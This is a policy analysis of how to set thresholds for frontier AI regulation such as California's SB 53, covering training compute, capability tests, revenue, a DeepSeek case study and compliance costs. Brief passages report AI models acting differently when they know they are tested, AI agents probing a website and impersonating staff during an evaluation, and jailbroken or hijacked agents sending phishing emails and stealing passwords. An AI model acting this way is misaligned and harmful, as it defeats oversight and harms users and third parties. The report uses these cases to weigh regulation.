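Timing matters because developers need to know that a duty applies before they can carry it out. A rule about handling training data is of little use if a developer learns only after release that it applies. Verification matters because a firm that decides for itself whether a law applies may decide that it doesn't. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York that left this decision to companies and met with widespread "null compliance". Most companies published nothing, and outsiders could not tell whether they were breaking the law or exempt.

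| Measure | When the developer knows it | How well anyone can measure it | Whether outsiders can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | As an estimate, before training starts | Fairly well, though methods differ on what to count | Yes, with records from whoever runs the computers; otherwise only roughly |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Once there is a model to test | Unevenly, with little agreement on which tests to trust | Yes, if they get access to the model |
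| Reach or impact | After release | Well for a paid service, badly for an open-weight model | Partly, through surveys and market data |

The measures most directly related to the danger become available last. Training compute is the only one of the three that a regulator could use before a model exists.

### The case for compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute mainly by pointing to scaling laws, which are observed regularities between the computation used to train a model and how accurately it predicts text. Better prediction tends to bring more abilities, some of which are dangerous. More capable models also tend to have more users, who rely on them more heavily. These links are only tendencies, and Heim and Koessler call compute an "imperfect proxy for risk".

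The practical advantages of a compute threshold are easier to establish. For a standard language model, engineers can estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A developer chooses both numbers when it plans the run, so it knows in advance whether it will cross a threshold. It also can't easily evade the threshold by using less compute, because a smaller run with the same methods normally produces a weaker model. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts most small firms without a revenue test.

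Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results would help determine which precautions those developers must take. Heim and Koessler would also allow some precautions to apply automatically at the compute threshold, as long as regulators could lift them later if they proved unnecessary.

A company that rents out computers can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's model. Outsiders who lack those records can make only much rougher estimates. When Epoch AI estimated training compute from models' test scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 operations but labeled the figure speculative, with a plausible range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. California's threshold falls within that range. A regulator would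 therefore need records from the developer or its cloud provider. A small laboratory that rents its chips may be easier to check than a large company that owns its data centers.

### How a fixed line drifts

The best-known objection is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

**Example: a threshold of 10^26 operations**

Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, the amount of computation needed today to train a model with some dangerous ability. If that amount halves every year, then in three years a developer could train an equally dangerous model with 1.25 × 10^25 operations, an eighth of the threshold.

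Most current estimates show faster progress than that. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found a twofold to sixfold improvement each year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly later models match an ability that an earlier model reached.

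| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Compute needed after three years | Time until 10^25 operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (the example) | 1.25 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The last row is hard to believe as a three-year forecast, because a single Nvidia H100 chip could perform that many operations in about two weeks. The data behind all of these estimates are also limited. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models directly and found yearly reductions of between two and 400 times, with a median of about ten, but it calls the method "quite unreliable".

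The smallest developers may gain less than the table implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimated a rate of progress of about 2.1 times a year and attributed 88% of the gains, on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help more in larger training runs. In one comparison that Ho describes, a modern design needed about a sixth of an older design's computation in a tiny experiment and one twenty-sixth in an experiment 30 times larger. If this pattern holds, a hobbyist benefits less from new methods than a laboratory with a large budget. But the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, a hundred-millionth of California's threshold, and left out improvements in data.

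Meanwhile, the computation used in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If both trends in the example continued for three years, the leading models would use 125 times as much computation as before, while matching the original ability would take only an eighth as much. A fixed compute threshold would then cover many models far behind the leading ones and still miss some as dangerous as those it was meant to cover.

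This is why experts disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that it must come down as training becomes more efficient. Heim and Koessler accept that reason for lowering it but also give reasons for raising it, such as better defenses against misuse or evidence that models near the threshold are harmless. They also consider "effective compute", which multiplies the number of operations by the gain in efficiency. This should track capability better, but a regulator would have to know the gain, and the published estimates that Ho collected range from 1.1 to 300 times a year.

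### What a count of operations leaves out

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes, has become a much larger part of training since Heim and Koessler wrote. They advised regulators to count only pre-training computation, partly because later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew. In July 2025, xAI said it had used roughly as much computation on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4. SB 53 counts computation from both, which now looks like the better choice.

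Training compute does not include the computation a model uses to answer. A model can solve harder problems if it reasons for longer, or if its user runs it a hundred times and keeps the best result, so a developer that allows this makes its system more capable without increasing its training compute. Differences in training methods also weaken the link between compute and capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

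Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, is harder to deal with. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, a developer could copy most of the abilities of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations using only 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European Union's threshold. DistilBERT was a small model with narrow uses, so distillation may be less efficient for frontier models.

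Distillation is one way of using synthetic data, which is training material that AI generates. Some of the computation that makes the new model capable therefore happens before its own training run. Under a recital in the EU's AI Act, developers should count the computation used to generate such data as part of training. SB 53 refers only to the original training run and later modifications.

New York's original bill also covered smaller models derived from large ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) described New York's coverage after the governor's amendments as identical to that of California's law, which has no such clause.

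### How many models and firms are above each line

Senator Wiener told California's lawmakers that only a limited number of laboratories can afford to train frontier models, and the available figures support this.

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list contains 33 models, from 12 developers, that it believed had used at least 10^25 operations. It could not rule out another 22. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives growth rates that imply about 77 models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2026.

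These figures are projections from the spring of 2025, and they cover models, not firms. Epoch AI's list has nearly three models per developer. At that ratio, the 30 models above 10^26 operations would come from about 11 developers worldwide, and the 77 above 10^25 from about 28. Both estimates may be too high, because a company's older models stay on the list as it adds new ones. Secret models would have the opposite effect.

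A state office could read the safety frameworks of 11 developers. The office's workload could become a better argument for exemptions later, because Epoch AI's main projection is that more than 200 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030.

California's threshold of 10^26 operations has already become less selective. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* described 10^26 operations as above the frontier. By late 2026, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* put leading models at roughly 10^27. The law therefore needs some way to tell the dangerous models above California's threshold from the ordinary ones.

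### Whether tests can carry legal weight

Tests for dangerous abilities could measure capability well enough to set legal duties. An evaluator might give a model software with a hidden flaw and see whether it can break in, or compare how far novices get on a laboratory task with and without the model's help. The results bear directly on the harms SB 53 lists. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds based on such tests promising, but say it is still unclear which evaluations are trustworthy enough. The question is becoming more pressing in California, which released next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" in November 2026, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

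Even carefully made tests contain mistakes. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports on Epoch AI's check of its own advanced mathematics test. Correcting the errors raised models' scores but left their rankings broadly the same. If a law had set a score threshold, the correction could have moved some models above it even though the models had not changed. The correction would probably have had less effect on a rule that compared each model with a reference model.

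High scores can also overstate what a model can do in practice. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two that lead its capabilities index. For a safety law, overstating capability is less worrying than understating it, because the error places extra duties on a developer whose model is less dangerous than it looks.

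A low score is harder to trust than a high one. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that better prompting, tools and fine-tuning can improve a model as much as five to 20 times more training compute would. A model that scores low may therefore score high later without more pre-training. Developers also have a reason not to try hard for a high score if it would bring heavier duties. Some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently. Tests can also be inconclusive, as when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make weapons.

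Testing can be hazardous. Epoch AI reported that AI agents probed its website and impersonated its staff during another organization's evaluation in October 2026, though they reached no private data. A state that required tests would also have to set security rules for the testers.

Tests are therefore better at detecting possible danger than at showing that a model is safe. A law can account for this by putting the burden of proof on the developer. A strong result on one credible test would be enough to impose heavier duties, while lifting them would require several tests by outsiders with full access, repeated whenever the model or its tools changed substantially. California does not yet have enough qualified testers for this. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, lists stronger evaluation among the state's unfinished tasks.

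### Counting users instead

Reach is the best of the three measures for harms that grow with use, such as millions of people relying on the same faulty system. The EU's AI Act treats 10,000 registered business users in the EU as one sign of high impact. But a regulator can't count users before release, and the developer of an open-weight model may never know how many people are running it. Those models can matter a great deal. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that in October 2026 the best open-weight model matched the cyber abilities that the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier.

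A threshold based on users would also miss a laboratory that does not release its models, even if it had the most capable model in the world. The EU's AI Act may still cover such a laboratory. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act can apply to models a company never releases. User counts are therefore a reasonable way to add duties for very popular services, but a poor way to decide which developers have any duties.

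### A size line or a second test

Compute is flawed enough that the law needs another measure beside it, as supporters of a revenue threshold could argue, but revenue does not correct any of the flaws. A company's sales do not show whether it has found a more efficient training method, used another model's outputs or let its model reason for longer.

Because SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds must both be met, the revenue threshold can't bring in a dangerous model that the compute threshold has missed.

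| Developer | Compute and revenue | Compute, then tests |
|---|---|---|
| No sales; 2 × 10^26 operations; tests find a dangerous ability | Lighter duties | Full duties |
| No sales; 2 × 10^26 operations; repeated tests find none | Lighter duties | Lighter duties |
| $2 billion in sales; 2 × 10^26 operations; repeated tests find none | Full duties | Lighter duties |
| No sales; distilled model with 6 × 10^24 operations and a dangerous ability | No duties | No duties |

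In the second row, the revenue threshold gives the right result only because that developer happens to have no sales. The threshold's real advantage is that it can be applied quickly and cheaply, while tests take time and will sometimes be wrong. That is a reason to keep requiring the most basic precautions, such as securing model weights and reporting incidents, at the compute threshold regardless of test results. The results would then determine only the heavier duties, so some protection would remain if a test was wrong.

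The EU already has part of this arrangement. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets or will meet the compute threshold, but it can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. A small developer with an unremarkable model can therefore seek an exemption that does not depend on its sales.

The distilled model in the last row needs a different remedy, because its developer would never have to run the tests. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* allows the Commission to designate a model as a systemic risk even if nobody has notified the Commission about it, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to such models. SB 53 gives the state no such power, so a developer whose only model is below 10^26 operations has none of a frontier developer's duties, however dangerous tests show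 the model to be.

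## What DeepSeek shows about small developers and risk

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example of a small developer with a highly capable model. Bommasani and colleagues relied on it when they advised California against generic size thresholds. But DeepSeek's models appear to fall below California's compute threshold, so SB 53 would not have covered them even without a revenue threshold.

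### DeepSeek in early 2025

Liang Wenfeng, who also controls the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in 2023. High-Flyer funded the company, which took no outside investment until 2026. DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024, and R1, a version of V3 trained to reason step by step, a month later. The company had fewer than 200 employees, according to press reports.

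DeepSeek's sales were small too. In March 2025, when its chatbot was already famous, the company calculated that it would earn about $562,000 a day if every user paid R1's full price. That is $205 million a year, but DeepSeek said its real revenue was much lower, partly because the chatbot was free.

Yet V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the company's own tests, and Bommasani and colleagues listed R1 among the frontier models of March 2025, alongside models from Google and OpenAI. Many investors had assumed that competing at this level required an enormous budget. When they began to doubt it in January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day.

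### What the $5.6 million paid for

Much of the surprise about DeepSeek came from the training cost of $5.576 million reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Nearly all of those hours went to pre-training, which used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for just under two months.

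DeepSeek acknowledged that this figure leaves out all the earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying chips. If an H800 cost $30,000, the 2,048 chips alone would have cost about $61 million.

Outside estimates of total spending are much higher, but they vary widely. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final run. If the share was 90% for V3, the project cost about $56 million. In January 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the servers DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer had cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. Spread over four years, a plausible working life for the chips, the total is about $640 million a year. DeepSeek has not confirmed the estimate, and some of the chips may have served High-Flyer's trading.

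### Training compute, from V3 to V4.1

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token, and only the active ones count toward training compute. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

V3's estimated training compute is a third of the European Union's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The estimate seems about right given the chip hours, because it would require each H800 to perform roughly 340 trillion operations a second, a believable speed for that chip. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at only $294,000, about a twentieth of the cost of V3's final run.

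V4-Pro, from 2026, is much closer to the European threshold. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives 9.7 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, only 3% below 10^25. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, and taught a single model to imitate them. If this later training used at least about 3% as much computing as pre-training, V4-Pro crossed the European threshold, though it would still be far below California's.

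In September, DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash, which it said outperformed V4-Pro, and began phasing out V4-Pro until a larger V4.1-Pro is ready. V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters for input and 16 billion for output. The announcement does not give the amount of training data, but pre-training very likely took fewer than 10^26 operations. Even if training had used all 24 billion parameters for every token, reaching 10^26 operations would have taken about 700 trillion tokens, 21 times as many as V4-Pro was trained on.

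Outsiders can make these estimates only because DeepSeek publishes its models' sizes and, for V3 and V4, the amount of training data. The leading American developers generally publish neither.

### Tests of safeguards and capabilities

In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that testers made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

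AI agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. The Commerce Secretary used the results to promote American AI, so some caution is warranted, but political framing is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 94% to 8%.

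An earlier test suggests that company size doesn't explain the weak safeguards. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated jailbreak to try 50 harmful prompts on several models. DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of them. Meta was one of the largest companies in the world, but its Llama 3.1 405B failed to block 96%. OpenAI's o1-preview failed to block 26%.

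Failing to refuse a harmful request is most dangerous when a model can give help that is hard to find elsewhere. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in February 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 had done worse than any other model in his company's test of whether models would reveal information useful for biological weapons. He added that he did not think DeepSeek's models were dangerous yet. Amodei runs a competitor, but this concession makes his criticism more credible.

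CAISI tested V4-Pro in April 2026, this time only for capability and cost. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* describes nine benchmarks in five fields, including two that developers could not have trained on. CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and modeled the chance of success as depending on the difference. Every 200 points of ability triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. If V4-Pro could solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

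V4-Pro solved an estimated 32% of difficult cybersecurity problems, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. CAISI concluded that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, close to the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek estimated the gap at three to six months, based on standard reasoning benchmarks.

A model eight months behind the frontier may still need strong safeguards. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it took the precaution of treating the model's reasoning version as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and added protections against misuse. If V4-Pro is equally capable in those areas, it needs similar protections, even though it used only about a tenth of the computing in California's threshold. CAISI did not test V4-Pro for weapons-related abilities, so this comparison is an inference from its general performance. It answered 90% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly,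 one percentage point less than Claude Opus 4.6.

The gap may have narrowed since then. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* (刘, 2026) reports that V4.1-Flash scored highest in DeepSeek's own comparison on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* describes the October update as even closer to frontier models. But V4-Pro looked better in DeepSeek's tests than in CAISI's, so the company's results for V4.1-Flash may also overstate its capabilities.

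### Whether each rule would have covered DeepSeek

DeepSeek's own sales were too low to meet SB 53's revenue threshold in early 2025, but High-Flyer's revenue would also count because Liang controlled both companies. High-Flyer did not publish its revenue, but press reports at the time said it managed about $8 billion. If it charged investors 1% of their assets a year and a fifth of any gains, its fees would be $80 million plus $16 million for each percentage point of return. It would pass the $500 million threshold in a year when its funds gained just over 26%. Whether DeepSeek fell in the upper or lower tier would then depend on how the Chinese stock market performed.

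According to *DeepSeek 完成史上最大规模融资* (宋, 2026), DeepSeek's annualized revenue had reached about $1 billion by October 2026, partly because it had raised prices. At that rate, it would earn $250 million in the last three months of the year. If it earned slightly more than that in the first nine months, its 2026 revenue would exceed $500 million, putting it above SB 53's revenue threshold in January 2027, two years after R1's release.

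A valuation test would not have worked for DeepSeek in early 2025, because no outside investor had valued the company. *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) reports that its first outside round, in June 2026, raised about $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion. Reuters' *DeepSeek secures funding for future growth* (2026) gives a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan, based on a Chinese filing in July.

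The new investors' revenues would probably not count toward DeepSeek's total, because Liang put in a controlling share of the money himself (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). Tencent, the largest outside investor, contributed about 10 billion yuan, which would buy only about 3% of the company at the valuation in the filing.

A spending test set at $1 billion a year would probably have missed DeepSeek in early 2025, since even SemiAnalysis's estimate averages less than that. A test that counted the full cost of chips in the year of purchase might have covered it, if DeepSeek had bought most of them in one year. The test would very likely cover DeepSeek now. In October the company was reportedly raising another 100 billion yuan, which would bring the total raised in half a year to about 150 billion yuan, or roughly $22 billion.

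| Test applied on its own | V3 and R1, early 2025 | V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million last year | No from its own sales; unknown with High-Flyer | Probably not from its own sales; possible from January 2027 |
| More than 250 staff | No, unless High-Flyer's staff count | Not public, but one team advertised about 150 engineering jobs in September |
| AI spending above $1 billion a year | Probably not | Very likely |
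| More than 10^25 operations | No | V4-Pro is very close and may be over |
| More than 10^26 operations | No | Almost certainly not |
| Dangerous capabilities in tests | Probably not | Possible, but no published result settles it |

If a law had required tests of safeguards as well as capabilities, those tests would have shown immediately that R1 was a problem, though not necessarily a catastrophic one.

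None of these models appears to exceed 10^26 operations, so neither SB 53's revenue threshold nor the spending test in the July text of the FRONTIER Act would have affected them. If California used the European figure of 10^25, V4-Pro might well qualify as a frontier model, and revenue would then determine DeepSeek's tier.

### The dispute over distillation

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later wrote in *Nature* that V3's training data included web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not added such answers deliberately. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes distillation from DeepSeek's own R1 series.

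Outputs from other models could have had a large effect on the later stages of training, where small amounts of data can matter. Appenzeller and Perault report that one of DeepSeek's distilled models used only about a million reasoning examples. Distillation is a less convincing explanation for the low cost of V3's pre-training. DeepSeek attributes that low cost to engineering it described in detail, such as using 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic.

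If distillation explains much of DeepSeek's performance, small developers will find it easier to follow the leaders than to overtake them. This modestly favors lighter duties for them, because the leaders' earlier models would usually give the public some warning of what small developers' models could do. But a developer can copy a model's abilities without copying its safeguards.

### A developer in another country

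State law would be hard to enforce against DeepSeek even if its models were above the compute threshold. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not require the company to be based in California, and a court could probably hear a case against a foreign company that offers its service to Californians. Collecting a penalty would be harder, because DeepSeek has few known assets in the United States and a Chinese court is unlikely to enforce an American state's fine. California's whistleblower protections would also be of little use to DeepSeek's employees in Hangzhou.

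California could pressure American companies that distribute or run DeepSeek's models, but SB 53 does not make those companies frontier developers. Even if the state blocked DeepSeek's app, people could still run weights they had already downloaded.

The EU has more leverage, since its AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, with some exceptions for open-source models. The EU can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A foreign developer could still leave the European market, and copies of its open-weight models would remain.

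None of this depends on the developer's size. Bommasani and colleagues' list of frontier models also included one each from Alibaba and Tencent. Both companies are far larger than DeepSeek, and California would have much the same difficulty enforcing its law against them.

### Which reading the figures support

DeepSeek spent far more than $5.6 million, as people who say it was never really small point out. But even the highest estimate here averages less than $1 billion a year, so a rule that used Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative spending threshold instead of the revenue threshold would probably not have covered DeepSeek in early 2025, though the company later became large by that measure.

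The figures better support the claim that a small firm can build a risky model, if "small" refers to sales and staff. DeepSeek had fewer than 200 employees when it built a model close to the frontier with very weak safeguards. The evidence that its early models could have contributed to a catastrophe is weak. The evidence for concern about V4-Pro is stronger but indirect.

DeepSeek therefore illustrates why revenue and headcount are poor guides to risk, but it is a weak argument for simply deleting SB 53's revenue threshold. If a San Francisco hedge fund had paid for the same models, California could easily have enforced its law, but the laboratory would still have had none of a frontier developer's duties because its models fell below the compute threshold. An exemption for small firms would matter to such a laboratory only if lawmakers lowered that threshold or let the state designate dangerous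 models below it.

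## What compliance costs small developers and how it affects competition

Revenue is a poor guide to which models are dangerous, so the case for SB 53's exemption depends largely on how much complying with the full duties would cost a small developer. No one has carefully estimated this for a small frontier laboratory, and no such laboratory appears to have published its compliance costs. Partial estimates suggest that paperwork costs hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and that testing and outside audits cost a few million. Strong security for model weights probably costs much more.

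### What governments estimated

California passed SB 53 without an official estimate of what it would cost developers. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) estimated only the state's costs under the July draft. The Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million in each later year, mostly on eight staff.

Neither side in the debate estimated the cost either. In a September floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025), the bill's sponsors promised "no burden on smaller companies", while the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, predicted a "heavy administrative burden" for startups. The sponsors meant companies below the compute threshold, so their promise does not cover a small company that has crossed it. The trade group objected to a $100 million training-cost threshold that the September text did not contain.

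The closest official estimate is for a rule the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, which would have required quarterly reports on advanced models and large computing clusters. According to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), the department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across no more than 15 companies, or 333 hours each if all 15 had to report. At $200 an hour, that is about $67,000 per company a year.

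Three trade groups called the estimate far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year, roughly ten times as much. Rinehart suspects officials routinely underestimate such costs, but a federal review Rinehart cites found large errors in both directions. One agency's estimate was as much as $270 million too low, and another was more than 12 million hours too high.

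### Documents and tests

For *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Rinehart, a policy analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, also asked several language models to estimate the work required by New York's RAISE Act as it stood in June 2025. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in later years. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000.

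Rinehart's estimate relies on language models' guesses, which are weak evidence, and it counts hours of work but not auditors' fees. Even so, Rinehart, who opposed the bill, concluded that compliance would take about one full-time employee, and the bill was more demanding than the law New York eventually adopted.

Complying with three such similar state laws should not cost three times as much as complying with one. Dunne expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. New York also accepts some federal incident reports in place of its own if the developer sends the state a copy at the same time, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

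Testing costs more than paperwork. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) priced the strictest draft of the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which the European Parliament had proposed. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it estimated three costs:

- €644,000 for internal tests, by five extra staff working for just over five months
- €410,000 for outside tests
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system, based on the European Commission's 2021 estimates for other AI systems.

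The total cost of compliance is about €1.4 million, or $1.5 million at the exchange rate of the time. The Future Society calculated that this was 0.07% of a total investment of nearly €2 billion. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the share was 1.34%, because the investment fell much faster than the cost of compliance.

The 0.07% figure is too low for a small laboratory. Most of the €2 billion is for buying chips, which a small laboratory might instead rent for a few months. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and it assumed salaries of at most about €425,000 a year, which may be too low for today's top researchers. The estimate is also per model, so a laboratory that released four new models a year could pay $6 million.

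### Outside audits

Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires independent audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates prices for four levels of audit, "with very high uncertainty".

At the lowest of four audit levels, auditors spend between a few weeks and a few months and mostly accept the company's statements without checking them. This might cost $300,000 to $600,000. At the second level, they spend months gathering direct evidence and can detect sloppy practices or failures to follow company policy. The cost rises to $1 million or more. The top two levels, which aim to catch deliberate deception, could cost several million dollars a year. The third is very difficult today, and the fourth is not yet feasible.

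These prices don't include the laboratory's own work. Its staff must sit for interviews, find records and give the auditors secure access to the model. In a company of 50 people, the auditors would probably need the same few researchers repeatedly.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the lowest level of audit for all frontier AI and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It suggests defining the most advanced developers as companies that have, within the past year, produced a system less than three months behind the best available. A small laboratory well behind the frontier would pay for the cheaper audit, while a company with a leading model would pay for the more expensive audit regardless of its sales.

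### Security for model weights

Security is probably the most expensive precaution and the hardest to price. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic expected its ASL-3 security standard to require roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. The standard is meant to stop most thieves, including organized criminals and company insiders, but not a government program aimed specifically at Anthropic.

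At a laboratory with 50 employees, that percentage would be only three to five people, which is almost certainly too few because much of the work does not shrink with headcount. If the laboratory needed a security team of 20, at $500,000 each including benefits, the team would cost $10 million a year before equipment. Renting computers from a large cloud company would reduce this cost, because the company already guards the building and maintains the hardware.

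There is no good estimate of what it would cost a developer to protect itself against a determined government. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most frontier laboratories had only just reached the second of five security levels. Reaching the fifth, which is for companies that are priority targets of a state's hackers, would require industry and government to work together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years.

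Extending SB 53's full duties to small developers would not force them to pay for expensive security precautions. The law requires a developer to follow its own security plan but sets no minimum for what the plan must include, so complying costs little.

### Cost as a share of a laboratory's budget

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) asserts that compliance would be "a small fraction of the overall cost of development". A California committee called SB 1047's duties "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. Available estimates make it possible to check these claims.

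Renting chips for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million under the assumptions used earlier for Safe Superintelligence. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost at around $100 million. The table uses $140 million for the run and $3 billion for a well-financed laboratory's funds.

| Duty or precaution | Estimated yearly cost | Share of a $140 million run | Share of $3 billion in funding |
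|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, reports and records, first year | $0.2–0.6 million | 0.2–0.4% | 0.01–0.02% |
| Extra testing and documentation for one model | $1.5 million | 1.1% | 0.05% |
| Audit at the lowest level | $0.3–0.6 million | 0.2–0.4% | 0.01–0.02% |
| Audit at the second level | $1 million or more | 0.7% or more | 0.03% or more |
| Security team of 20 | $10 million | 7% | 0.3% |
| Security against a determined government | No good estimate | Unknown | Unknown |

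A laboratory that paid the higher figure for paperwork, tested one model and bought a $1 million audit would spend about $3.1 million a year, which is 2.2% of the cost of the training run and 0.1% of its $3 billion in funds. Adding the security team brings the total to $13.1 million, or about 9% of the cost of the run and 0.4% of the funds. Even if the costs other than security were triple these figures, a laboratory with $3 billion could easily pay them.

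Compliance would be harder for a laboratory with much less money. If it had raised $300 million to last three years, the duties other than security would use 3% of its funds, and adding the security team would bring this to 13%. It could still afford the framework and the tests, but the security team would compete with research for money.

Penalties would add to the risk. In New York, three violations could cost up to $7 million ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others), or 5% of the cost of the training run. Cooley notes that the maximums in the original law were ten times as high.

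As training costs change, these percentages will move in opposite directions for different laboratories. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of the final training run for leading models has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and puts the cost of 2026 frontier training programs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. For laboratories that keep up, compliance becomes a smaller share of the budget. But a run at the threshold of 10^26 operations gets cheaper as chips improve. If its cost fell to $35 million, the same $3.1 million in compliance costs would equal 9% of that. The cost argument for lighter duties would then be much stronger for laboratories just above the threshold, many of which would be well behind the frontier.

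### Small firms and the cost of regulation in general

Evidence from other industries does not show that regulation always burdens the smallest firms most. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) used detailed records of jobs at US workplaces and descriptions of each job's tasks to calculate the share of a firm's wage bill spent on complying with government rules. The average share from 2002 to 2014 was between 1.34% and 3.33%, depending on how broadly they defined compliance work.

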